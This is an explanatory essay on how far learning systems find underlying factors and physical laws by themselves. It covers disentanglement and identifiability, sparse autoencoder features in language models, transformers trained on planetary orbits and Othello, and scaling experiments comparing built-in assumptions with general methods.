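Another way to describe unlabelled data is to recover the separate factors that produced them, which researchers call *disentanglement*. *Disentangled Representation Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a standard collection of computer-drawn rooms. The pictures differ in the size, shape and colour of an object, the colours of the wall and floor, and the viewing angle. In a disentangled representation, changing one of these factors would change only one part of the picture's code.

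Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible in general without inductive biases. The simplest case has two factors. Suppose a program draws balls using a number z₁ for size and a number z₂ for brightness. It picks both independently from the standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now rotate the two numbers by 45 degrees:

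u = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

The new numbers u and v are both Gaussian with mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of z₁ and z₂, which is 0. Jointly Gaussian numbers with zero covariance are independent, so u and v are also two independent standard Gaussians.

A second program could therefore pick u and v, calculate z₁ = (u + v)/√2 and z₂ = (v − u)/√2, and draw the same ball. Raising u alone makes the ball both larger and dimmer, so any code that separates size from brightness mixes up u and v. But both programs produce each picture with the same probability, so a learner that sees only pictures can't tell which program made them, however many it sees.

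The trick also works for other distributions if we first stretch the scale of each factor until its distribution is Gaussian, then rotate, and then undo the stretching. Locatello and colleagues proved that any two or more independent factors with a probability density can be replaced, in infinitely many ways, by new factors that have the same joint distribution but each depend on every old factor.

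Statisticians had already met this problem in *independent component analysis*, which tries to recover independent signals from mixtures, such as two voices from the recordings of two microphones. If each recording is a weighted sum of the voices, and at most one voice has a Gaussian distribution, the solution is unique except for the order and scale of the voices. To see why, suppose two independent factors each take any value from −1 to 1 with equal probability. Plotted against each other, they fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees turns it into a diamond, and the new coordinates are no longer independent, because when one is near its largest value, the other must be near zero. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 that the solution is no longer unique if the mixing can be nonlinear, which allows stretching as well as rotation.

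Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility that disentanglement can work in practice. Their theorem covers arbitrary factors, but real-world factors may have a structure that a learner could exploit. To do so, the learner needs a bias that leads it to one answer, and that bias has to match the world. Locatello and colleagues then tested whether the leading methods had such a bias.

All six methods they tested were variants of one design, the variational autoencoder. One network (the encoder) reduces a picture to a few numbers, here ten, and another (the decoder) rebuilds the picture from them. Training tries to maximise roughly

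accuracy of the rebuilt picture − β × departure of the code from independent standard Gaussians,

where β is a number that the researcher sets. According to Wang and colleagues, a larger β gives more disentangled codes but worse pictures. The other methods penalise dependence between the ten numbers in different ways.

Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 models with the same network architecture, running each method with six penalty settings, on seven datasets, from 50 random starting points. They used datasets such as the drawn rooms, where researchers know the true factors and can score the codes. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) reports that the choice of objective explained only 37% of the variance in scores. Settings and random starting points mattered more, and a model with a bad setting and a lucky start could easily outscore one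 with the best setting and an unlucky start.

It was also hard to pick out the good models without labels. Settings that had worked on another dataset beat a random choice only 59.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Measures that the program could calculate during training, such as how well it rebuilt the pictures, were mostly unrelated to the scores. A random number often had more influence on whether a model separated the factors than the objective designed to separate them.

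This supports Dunietz's claim that people choose the patterns, at least for these methods, because people had to select the results. It is weaker evidence of a limit on capability, because Locatello and colleagues found no sign that disentangled codes let models learn later tasks from fewer examples. If a program does as well with u and v as with size and brightness, the mixed code is a problem mainly for people who want to read it. Other studies they cite did find benefits, for instance in visual reasoning puzzles. These were also small networks trained mainly on artificial pictures, so the figures don't apply to today's large models.

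### What makes the answer unique

A problem is *identifiable* if the data and the stated assumptions together allow only one answer, apart from trivial differences such as the order of the factors. The problem of the drawn balls becomes identifiable with fairly little extra information. The human role depends on where that information comes from.

**Groups or time order.** Suppose the program drew some balls on Monday and some on Tuesday, and the variance of brightness rose from 1 to 4 on Tuesday. Size and brightness are independent on both days. But the covariance of u and v is half the difference between the variances of size and brightness, so it goes from 0 on Monday to (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5 on Tuesday. A learner that looks for factors that are independent on each day would reject u and v. Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka extended this idea to nonlinear mixtures in 2016. They trained a network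 to tell which stretch of a recording each sample came from, and proved that this recovers the sources under certain conditions.

A clock can supply the dates, and nobody has to tell the learner about brightness. Somebody did have to think of the assumption that the factors are independent within each day and vary differently between days, but that assumption is the same for balls, voices and brain recordings.

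**Paired examples.** If two pictures show the same ball under different lighting, so that z₂ rises by 1 and z₁ stays the same, then u falls by 0.71 and v rises by 0.71. A learner that prefers codes in which few numbers change between paired pictures will therefore choose size and brightness. A person who assembles such pairs by hand has already decided which factors are worth separating. A video camera produces pairs without anyone making that decision, because usually only a few things change from one frame to the next. Natural pairs are less reliable, though. If every ball in the video rolls away from both the lamp and the camera, it looks smaller and dimmer at the same time, and the learner will choose the wrong code.

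**Sparsity.** A code is *sparse* if most of its numbers are zero for any given input. Suppose that nine balls in ten have the standard size, nine in ten have the standard brightness, and z₁ and z₂ record departures from these standards. Then z₁ and z₂ have an average of 0.2 nonzero values per picture, while u and v have 0.38, because both are nonzero whenever z₁ or z₂ is, which happens in 19% of pictures. A learner that prefers codes with fewer nonzero numbers would therefore choose size and brightness. An engineer can build in this preference without knowing what the factors are, but it only leads to the right answer if the factors really are sparse.

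**Interventions.** So far the factors have been independent, but real ones often cause each other. Wang and colleagues describe a lamp shining on a swinging pendulum. The position of the lamp and the angle of the pendulum together determine the position and length of the shadow, so a program that looks for four independent factors makes a false assumption. *Causal representation learning* tries to recover the factors and the causal links between them from raw data such as pictures. Interventions help because they break some of these links. Moving the lamp changes the shadow but not the swing of the pendulum, and shading part of the wall changes the visible shadow but not the position of the lamp.

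Chandler Squires and colleagues proved in 2023 that when all the relationships are linear, one intervention on each hidden factor is enough, and that if even one factor lacks an intervention, different models can fit the data equally well. So something has to act on the system. This can be a scientist, a robot arm that pushes things around, or sometimes an accident such as a power cut.

Such theorems establish when a unique answer exists, but they don't necessarily provide a program that finds it. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025), Gamella, Bing and Runge tested methods from several different approaches on an optical experiment whose inputs they controlled and which they had built to satisfy the core assumptions of the field. None of the methods recovered the inputs, and most also failed on a simpler simulated version of the experiment.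 These failures mean that nobody can yet treat this branch of theory as proof that machines discover causes by themselves. They don't show that people would have to name the factors, since the failure on simulated data points to a problem with the methods rather than with the information in the data.

### Sparse autoencoders: concepts inside language models

Researchers now use sparsity to look for the concepts that language models rely on. For each piece of text, a model calculates long lists of numbers, called activations. A single number often responds to several unrelated things, so reading the numbers one by one explains little. A popular hypothesis is that the model stores each concept as a direction in the space of activations, and that it stores more concepts than it has numbers but uses only a few at a time.

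A *sparse autoencoder* tries to recover these directions. *BehaviorBox* (2025) sets out the usual equations. For a list of activations x, the program calculates

f = σ(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂f + b₂.

Here f is a much longer list, σ replaces negative numbers by zero, and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x. Training adjusts the W's and b's to make

(the squared distance between x and x̂) + λ × (the sum of the entries of f)

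as small as possible. The penalty λ pushes most entries of f to zero, so the program has to rebuild x from a few directions, which are the columns of W₂. Each entry of f with its direction is a *feature*. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and try to describe what they have in common, or ask a language model to do it. In a design called TopK, the program simply keeps the k largest entries of f and sets the rest to zero.

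Nobody gives the program a list of concepts. If it always found the same ones, that would be good evidence that the data and a general preference for sparsity are enough to determine them. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that, without further assumptions, no objective of this kind can reliably separate two features that always occur together.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how far the features depend on chance. They trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, and changed only the random numbers from which training started. Then they matched each feature in one with a feature in the other so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They did this twice, once using the directions in W₁ and once using those in W₂. A feature counted as shared if both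 matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

The two runs shared 42% of about 32,000 features for Pythia 160M, a small research model, and 30% of 131,000 features for Meta's larger Llama 3 8B. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a run appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features were meaningful. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted quite well when it would be active. The closest match in another run responded to fragments of words, often in languages other than English.

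Older sparse autoencoders, which use the penalty λ, agreed with each other more than TopK ones did. Earlier studies of the language model GPT-2 used the older design with fewer features and found that over 90% were shared. Longer training increased the overlap, while adding features reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is a useful way to divide up the activations but shouldn't be treated as the only correct list.

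But there are several reasons why two runs might disagree, and only one of them is that the data fit several answers equally well. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, separate them in a theorem. Suppose one run uses all the data and another a random fraction. As the data grow, the features of the two runs become identical, up to their order, under four conditions:

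1. Both runs have the same design and objective.
2. There are enough data for the measured error to approach the true average error.
3. Training gets close to the best possible solution.
4. All the best solutions contain the same features.

Only the fourth condition is identifiability. Paulo and Belrose blame the third for the disagreement, because the objective has many solutions that no small adjustment can improve, and training can stop at any of them. If they are right, a better search might remove much of the disagreement without any human opinion about concepts.

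Ghosh and colleagues' experiments show that the amount of data matters too. On Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, they compared sparse autoencoders trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). With 5 million tokens, only 2% of the features had a close match in the largest run. With 50 million, 29% did. Yet even the smallest run rebuilt the activations almost as well as the largest. So a program's features can still be changing when its score has almost stopped improving, and an engineer who looks only at the score won't notice. More data can't fully solve this, since Paulo and Belrose trained on 8 billion tokens of text and still found 42%.

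Sparse autoencoder designs also build in assumptions about the shape of concepts. According to *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), the standard design assumes that a flat boundary can separate the activations that contain a concept from those that don't. TopK assumes that concepts differ in angle and all take up the same number of dimensions. The paper tested these designs on concepts that broke their assumptions, and argues that a sparse autoencoder may miss such concepts entirely.

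*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) questions the more basic assumption that a concept is a direction. Suppose a language model stores the days of the week as seven points around a circle. A standard sparse autoencoder would look for a few directions that together span the circle. An alternative the paper describes treats concepts as points and places landmarks around the circle. Both can describe the circle, but they give a researcher different lists of concepts. Here people do specify the geometry of the patterns in advance, though not their subject. Whether a program could choose the geometry itself is an open problem. The accuracy of the rebuilt activations may be a poor guide to that choice, because very different features can rebuild them about equally well.

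Other studies find more agreement than the percentages of shared features suggest. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Lan and colleagues in which features spanned similar spaces, even in different language models. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) suggests this is because many of the features that change between runs are different choices of axes within the same small region. To test this, the researchers made artificial data from 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space, letting 80 point in any direction and confining the other 20 to a single plane. The 80 came back almost perfectly whatever the random start, but each of the 20 had only about a one-in-four chance of reappearing.

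This is much like the rotated balls. A point in a plane can be written as a combination of many different pairs of directions, so the activations can determine the plane without determining its axes. Ghosh and colleagues add, in their summary of this research, that the unstable features contribute little to rebuilding the activations or to the model's predictions. If real models behave like the artificial data, the most important features are mostly stable and the plane is stable, but its axes vary between training runs, so a researcher who names one axis is describing only a single run.

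## An experiment on planetary orbits: predicting positions without finding the law

Nobody knows the right list of concepts inside a language model, so it's hard to tell whether a program has found it. Simulated planets make an easier test, because the researchers wrote the law that moves them. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus, which predicts positions very well. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravitation that also explains the tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained only to predict positions also learns Newton's law.

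The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each. For each system, they recorded the positions of the sun and planets 1,000 times, at one-week intervals in half of the systems and six-month intervals in the rest. They divided each axis into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and gave every bin its own token. The dataset contained 20 billion tokens. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict what came next in each sequence.

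The model predicted positions in new solar systems very well, with an R² (the share of the variation in positions that the predictions account for) above 0.9999. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the last position. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

Vafa and colleagues call this network a foundation model, a term that usually means a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. *Harvard and MIT Study*, an article in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, objects to that usage. The objection is fair, since this network was trained only on orbits, and its failures don't necessarily carry over to much larger and more general models.

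### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues examined how the network generalises when it learns a new task from a few examples, rather than searching it for Newton's law. They call this test an *inductive bias probe*. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that any such generalisation depends on an inductive bias, and a network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should be biased towards Newtonian quantities.

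It is easiest to follow in one of their simpler experiments, where a walker moves along a line of five positions. The data are lists of steps (left, right or stay), and the *state* is the walker's current position. From position 1, "right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" both lead to position 2. The probe has five steps:

1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Take a copy of the trained network and *fine-tune* it, meaning train it a little further, on 100 lists of steps with the labels of their final positions.
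3. Let the copy predict the labels of other lists.
4. Do this 100 times, each time with new random labels and a fresh copy.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of lists.

If the network generalises by position, two lists that end in the same place always get the same label, while two that end in different places get the same label only about half the time, by coincidence. The researchers scored both properties from 0 (no better than an uninformative model) to 1 (perfect). The transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same position alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Yet the step to which each network gave the highest probability was always legal.

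For the planets, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The labels were random weighted sums of these quantities. Vafa and colleagues compared the network with an "oracle", a simple program given the true state. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

### Five wrong laws of gravity

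The researchers also tested gravity directly. Newton's law gives the force between two bodies as

F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on the true forces at 1% of the points along the orbits of our own eight planets. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and applied *symbolic regression*, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five random samples of the network's predictions and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance, and another was sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

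As a check, they ran the same search on predictions from an oracle that looked up the two most similar known states. The search found Newton's law in all five samples, so the search itself works. But the oracle was given the masses and distances, and working out that these are the relevant quantities is a large part of discovering the law.

Vafa and colleagues say the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. It is safer to conclude only that the network hadn't learned Newton's law. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, and if its predictions follow no short formula, a search for one may well return a different result for each sample.

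Asking for the force is also a problem because force depends on the planet's mass, which no learner could work out from the positions. Gravity accelerates heavy and light planets equally, so a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit. The researchers partly dealt with this by including two true force values from each test system in the training data, which is enough to calculate the product of the masses. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both bodies visibly move, and got another wrong formula, m₁/eʳ. The force always points at the sun, whatever the masses are, so missing masses can't explain errors in the predicted direction.

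Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) came close to repeating the experiment in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. Their transformer was almost the same size and used the same number of bins, but they trained it on only 100,000 systems, a hundredth as many, with one planet each. They then fine-tuned it on 25 true forces per orbit. The force directions it predicted had an average cosine similarity of 0.34 with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. This supports the original finding, though the smaller training set gave the network less chance to learn the law.

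Vafa and colleagues also tested OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, three commercial language models from 2025 whose training text surely included Newton's law. Each model received 450 positions from each of five solar systems, with the strength of the force at ten of them, but the prompt didn't identify these numbers as forces. Most of the force predictions for the other positions were poor. The test was small, and the models' makers have since replaced them. It also measured whether the models could recognise a familiar law in unlabelled numbers, which is a different skill from discovering one.

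### Othello: boards with the same legal moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any enemy discs they trap. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on 20 million games, written only as lists of moves. They write in the text of their paper that the networks' top predictions were legal about 90% of the time, but the figures in their detailed results are 99.2% to 99.9%.

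The probe used random labels for boards instead of positions on a line. The trained transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, training on millions of games had not made the transformer more likely to rely on the board.

Other results in the same paper are more favourable. When the researchers fine-tuned the transformer to identify which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for an untrained one. So learning to predict moves did give the network useful information about the board.

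The transformer seems to have relied mostly on the set of legal next moves. Two different boards can allow the same moves, for instance if they differ only in a disc that affects none of those moves. The transformer's score for telling boards apart was 0.46 when the boards had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they didn't, and the other four kinds of network showed the same gap. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the whole board. The reconstructions often had discs of the wrong colour but still allowed exactly the right moves.

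The training objective explains this well. It rewarded the networks for predicting the next move, so distinguishing two boards with the same legal moves brought no immediate benefit. The people who chose the objective influenced which differences between boards the networks would keep, probably without thinking about particular discs.

But a disc that makes no difference now may matter ten moves later. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained their own Othello transformer and measured what pushed it to represent each disc. For discs with no effect on the next move, the push from predicting that move was indistinguishable from zero. But a transformer can reuse its earlier calculations when it predicts later moves, and it applies the same weights at every point in the game. Both properties pushed it to represent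 these discs anyway, though less reliably than the others.

Researchers can read most of the board from such a network. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) used a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the network's activations that researchers train to read out a chosen quantity. On an earlier Othello network, whose predicted moves were legal in 99.94% of positions, the probe identified the contents of a square with 99% accuracy when it classed discs as "mine" or "theirs", but with only 75% accuracy when it classed them as black or white. The first researchers to study this network had looked for black and white, so they at first missed the encoding it had learned, which nobody had specified.

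The fact that a probe can read the board from the network doesn't prove that the network uses it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that earlier experimenters changed the predicted moves by altering the activations along the directions the probe found, which suggests that the network does use the board. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) found only a weak causal link between the board a probe reads out and the next move. These results are compatible with those of Vafa and colleagues, because a network can contain a fairly complete board and still rely on something coarser when it has to learn a new task from 100 examples.

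### Three assumptions that lead to Kepler or Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) set out to explain why the orbit network had failed. They changed three assumptions in its design, none of them about gravity.

Liu and colleagues started with the bins. Each bin starts training as a random list of 768 numbers, so bins 3,500 and 3,501 are no more alike than two bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The network has to learn from the data which bins are neighbours. They found that in the original network, the best linear map from these lists to the real coordinates had an R² of only 0.86. On that map, a circular orbit became four blurry clouds. Newton's law requires the distance r, which is hard to calculate from such a distorted map.

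To see what a good map requires, they trained small networks on simple waves in one dimension, with V bins and D training tokens. The error of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · D^(−1.15) · V^(1.33).

With 10,000 tokens, this gives an R² of about 0.99 for 128 bins but 0.87 for 1,024 bins. Doubling the number of bins, V, multiplies the error by 2^1.33, or about 2.5. Because the error is proportional to 1/D^1.15, where D is the amount of data, an equally good map then needs 2^(1.33/1.15) ≈ 2.2 times as much data.

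The formula shouldn't be applied far beyond the small networks it came from. For 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, it predicts an almost perfect map, but the actual R² was 0.86. Liu and colleagues also found that progress in larger runs slowed markedly once there was a lot of data. A simpler solution is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby positions are similar from the start and the network doesn't have to learn a map.

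Vafa and colleagues had tried continuous coordinates and found that they worked worse than bins. Liu and colleagues traced this to accumulating errors. When a network predicts a long path, each prediction becomes part of the input for the next, and small errors grew until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off into space. Bins limit this growth by forcing each prediction onto a fixed grid. Liu and colleagues addressed the problem by adding random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the correct next position as the target, so the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates beat bins at every amount of data tested.

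Even then, the network didn't find Newton's law. That took a change to the attention window, the number of past positions the network can use. In Newtonian mechanics, two successive positions are enough to predict the next. Write r(t) for the planet's position at time t, measured from the sun, and Δt for the time between observations. Then approximately

r(t + Δt) = 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a Δt².

The first two terms continue the planet's path in a straight line at the same speed. The last term corrects this for the acceleration a, which points toward the sun and has size GM/r², where M is the sun's mass. In these simulations GM was 1 and Δt was 0.2, so the correction is 0.04 at distance 1 and 0.01 at distance 2. A network given only two positions can easily continue the straight line, but it still has to learn the correction, which follows the inverse-square law.

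A network with a long window has another option. Every point (x, y) on an ellipse with the sun at one focus satisfies

distance from the sun = p − bx − cy,

where p, b and c are fixed for each orbit. Three past positions are enough to calculate these three numbers, and further positions help to average out errors. The network can then continue the ellipse without calculating any force. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to find out which quantities the networks had computed:

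| | Window of 2 positions | Window of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| R² for the force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| R² for the shape of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| Error of long predictions | higher | lower |

At intermediate window lengths, the networks gradually became more Keplerian as the window grew. The ellipse is a true description of these orbits, so the long-window network found a real pattern, though not the one the physicists wanted. That pattern also worked better for the task, since longer windows gave more accurate predictions.

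This makes it hard to automate the choice of window. A program that tried every window from 2 to 100 and kept the one with the lowest prediction error would choose a long one and find ellipses. To find forces, it would need another criterion, such as a preference for rules that use few inputs, or good performance around unfamiliar stars. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that computes forces would handle unfamiliar situations better, but they didn't test this. Such a criterion wouldn't have to be specific to gravity, so the same one could be used for pendulums or electric charges.

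Liu and colleagues already knew the law, and they explain that they chose a window of two positions because Newton's equation requires two. The choice also depended on their simplified data, in which the sun's mass never changed. In the original experiment it ranged from 0.5 to 5 solar masses. Two positions give a planet's velocity but not the strength of the pull on it, and the network would need at least a third to infer that from how sharply the path bends. Limiting the window is a generic assumption, but somebody who didn't know the physics would have had little reason to settle on exactly two positions.

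The evidence for a Newtonian network is also weaker than the R² of 0.999 suggests. A linear probe shows that the force can be read from the activations, but it doesn't show that the network would apply the force to a new task, and Liu and colleagues didn't run the inductive bias probe on their networks. They acknowledge that the researcher has to know beforehand what to look for. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own method, which can only test a network against a law that somebody has already proposed.

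### Programs that recover laws

Other programs have recovered physical laws, usually with more help than Liu and colleagues gave theirs. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson reported that their program had found laws of motion in recordings of pendulums and springs without any prior knowledge of physics, but Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer showed in 2012 that its way of scoring formulas already incorporated Newton's second law and related equations. Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data in 2023. As Vafa and colleagues point out, though, Lemos's team had built Newton's laws of motion into the network, so it only had to find how the force depends on mass and distance.

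Giving a network more physics during training doesn't always improve its force predictions. Christou and colleagues trained one version of their network to predict the true forces along with the positions. After the same fine-tuning as before, its force directions were slightly less accurate than the plain network's, with an average cosine similarity of 0.28 instead of 0.34. Another version, which received no information about forces, reached 0.54. It used positions relative to the star and was also trained to predict how its internal description of a planet would change as the planet moved. Each version was trained only once, and the scores varied a lot between orbits, so the ranking could change. But the result suggests that a general assumption about how things change over time can help more than training on the true forces.

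In the same experiments, a physicist's choice did help in one case. When Christou and colleagues made the network predict angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, its average squared forecast error across five training runs fell from 0.86 to 0.14. With a comparable quantity that isn't constant, the average error was 2.0, but angular momentum gave the lower error in only three of the five matched runs.

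*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) tested video models trained only to predict pixels, with no physics in their objective, and found that they reproduced physical laws "to varying degrees". Reproducing a law in a video is still closer to Kepler's achievement than to Newton's, because the model doesn't have to isolate the law or apply it to another kind of problem.

*AI-Newton* (2025) comes closer to discovery in Newton's sense. The program works through noisy experiments, defines its own concepts, looks for laws that hold in particular experiments and then tries to generalise them. According to its developers, it rediscovered Newton's second law, the conservation of energy and the law of gravitation without supervision or prior physical knowledge. Schmidt and Lipson's claim is a reason to be cautious about the lack of prior knowledge, because assumptions can be built into how a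 program constructs and scores its formulas. The developers did decide how *AI-Newton* could form concepts and what would count as a general law. If their description is accurate, though, they didn't have to tell it which quantities matter, which is what the oracle in the orbit experiment needed to be told.

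## Experiments at scale: whether data and search can replace built-in assumptions

The orbit network trained on 20 billion tokens and still didn't learn Newton's law. A person's decision to limit its memory to two positions did help. Many AI researchers expect such decisions to matter less as data and computing power grow. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from rewards), made the best-known case for that view in a short essay.

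In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued from 70 years of AI history that general methods that use a lot of computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. In 1997, a chess program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Sutton attributes this pattern to the falling cost of computation. Encoding knowledge improves results within a typical research project, but it tends to complicate a method in ways that make it harder to scale, so progress eventually stalls.

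These striking examples aren't controlled comparisons, because the winner usually differed from the losers in several ways at once. Deep Blue, the 1997 chess program, combined search with a book of opening moves that grandmasters had helped to prepare.

Sutton's essay leads to testable predictions. He wrote that modern vision networks had discarded hand-designed features and kept only convolution and certain kinds of invariance. But he also listed space and symmetries among the things people shouldn't build in, because programs should discover them. If he is right, more general methods should eventually outperform convolution, and building in symmetries should stop helping. He wanted people to build in "only the meta-methods", chiefly search and learning, so even on his view people choose some assumptions, though very general ones.

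### When a general method catches up

To see what such tests have to measure, suppose a specialised model has an error of 0.8·n^(−0.25) after n training examples, and a general model has an error of 2·n^(−0.30).

| Training examples | Specialised model | General model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.0% | 12.6% |
| 1 million | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| 91 million | 0.82% | 0.82% |
| 1 trillion | 0.080% | 0.050% |

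The errors are equal when n^0.05 = 2/0.8 = 2.5, so n = 2.5²⁰, or about 91 million. The number in front determines a model's initial error, and the exponent determines how fast that error falls. The built-in assumption gives the specialised model a lower initial error but makes it improve more slowly, which is the situation Sutton describes.

An assumption could also lower the initial error without affecting the exponent. If both exponents were 0.25, the general model would always have 2.5 times the specialised model's error, and it would need 2.5⁴ ≈ 39 times as many examples to match it. If the assumption improved the exponent too, the ratio between the errors would keep growing as both models were given more examples.

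Small errors in the exponents greatly change the predicted crossing point. If the general model's exponent were 0.29 instead of 0.30, it would need 8.9 billion examples to catch up, not 91 million. Experiments on small models are therefore a poor guide to when, or whether, two curves will cross.

### Pictures without convolution

In 2020 the best image recognition programs were still convolutional networks, which apply the same filters at every position in an image. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) dropped most of that design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. They cut each picture into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, and gave the patches to a standard transformer as if they were words. A 224 × 224 pixel picture becomes 14 × 14 = 196 patches of that size. At the start of training, this *vision transformer* has no information about which patches are neighbours.

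When trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, the vision transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size, but they were more accurate when trained on larger collections. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained both kinds of network on random subsets of a collection of 303 million pictures. With 9 million pictures, one vision transformer did much worse than a convolutional network of about the same speed, but it did better with 90 million or more. With the full collection, vision transformers needed a quarter to half as much computation to reach the same accuracy. The researchers concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias", meaning the assumptions built into a network.

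The network also learned the two-dimensional layout of the image, which engineers used to supply. Each of the 196 places had its own list of numbers, which started out uninformative. After training, nearby places had similar lists, and so did places in the same row or column.

These curves crossed as Sutton would predict, but convolution has remained more competitive than his essay suggests. According to *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), later researchers trained the older networks with modern procedures and reached similar accuracy. So at this scale the assumption behind convolution seems to have become unnecessary, but not much of a handicap. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* also describes an attempt to train vision transformers on less data, with an 84-million-parameter convolutional network as the teacher. The assumption could still influence those transformers through the teacher's answers.

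Cutting a picture into patches still builds in the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) removed that assumption by treating every pixel as a separate token, which gave better results than patches on all three kinds of task in the study. But it also takes far more computation, because a transformer compares every token with every other. A 224 × 224 picture has 256 times as many pixels as 16 × 16 patches, so the number of comparisons rises about 65,000-fold. Engineers who use patches may do so only because treating pixels separately takes too much computation.

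### Rotations: built in or learned

If someone turns a molecule around, the forces on its atoms turn with it. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples. An *equivariant* network has it built in, because for every rotation g and input x its calculation f satisfies

f(g·x) = g·f(x).

There is also a middle way, called *data augmentation*, in which researchers train an ordinary network on rotated copies of the examples.

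Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one that followed the same blueprint as closely as possible. They simulated 400,000 scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide. Given the objects' surfaces at two moments, each network had to predict the surfaces at the next. The training budgets ran from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs, where a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. For a budget of C FLOPs, the best errors followed

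- ordinary transformer: 1.03 / C^0.268
- equivariant transformer: 0.14 / C^0.236

At every budget tested, the equivariant network, which has symmetry built in, had about half the error of the ordinary transformer. The exponents for how quickly each network's error fell with compute have 95% confidence intervals that overlap almost entirely (0.213 to 0.284 and 0.212 to 0.267), so built-in symmetry made no clear difference to the rate of improvement. If we took the central estimates literally, the ordinary transformer would catch up at around 10²⁷ FLOPs, but that is 100 million times the largest budget in the experiment, too far to extrapolate reliably.

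In another test, Brehmer and colleagues kept the budget at 10¹⁸ FLOPs and reduced the number of different examples, and the equivariant network's lead grew. But the ordinary network did just as well when it trained on randomly transformed copies of the examples and went through the data thousands of times. They also warn that two networks with the same FLOP count could differ tenfold in training time, partly because the equivariant one used many small operations that their hardware handled inefficiently.

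In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found a much larger benefit. They trained four network designs on up to 34 million molecules to predict a molecule's energy and the force on each atom, which chemists otherwise get from slow quantum-mechanical calculations. All four designs repeatedly update the information held for each atom using information from other atoms, but they handle geometry differently.

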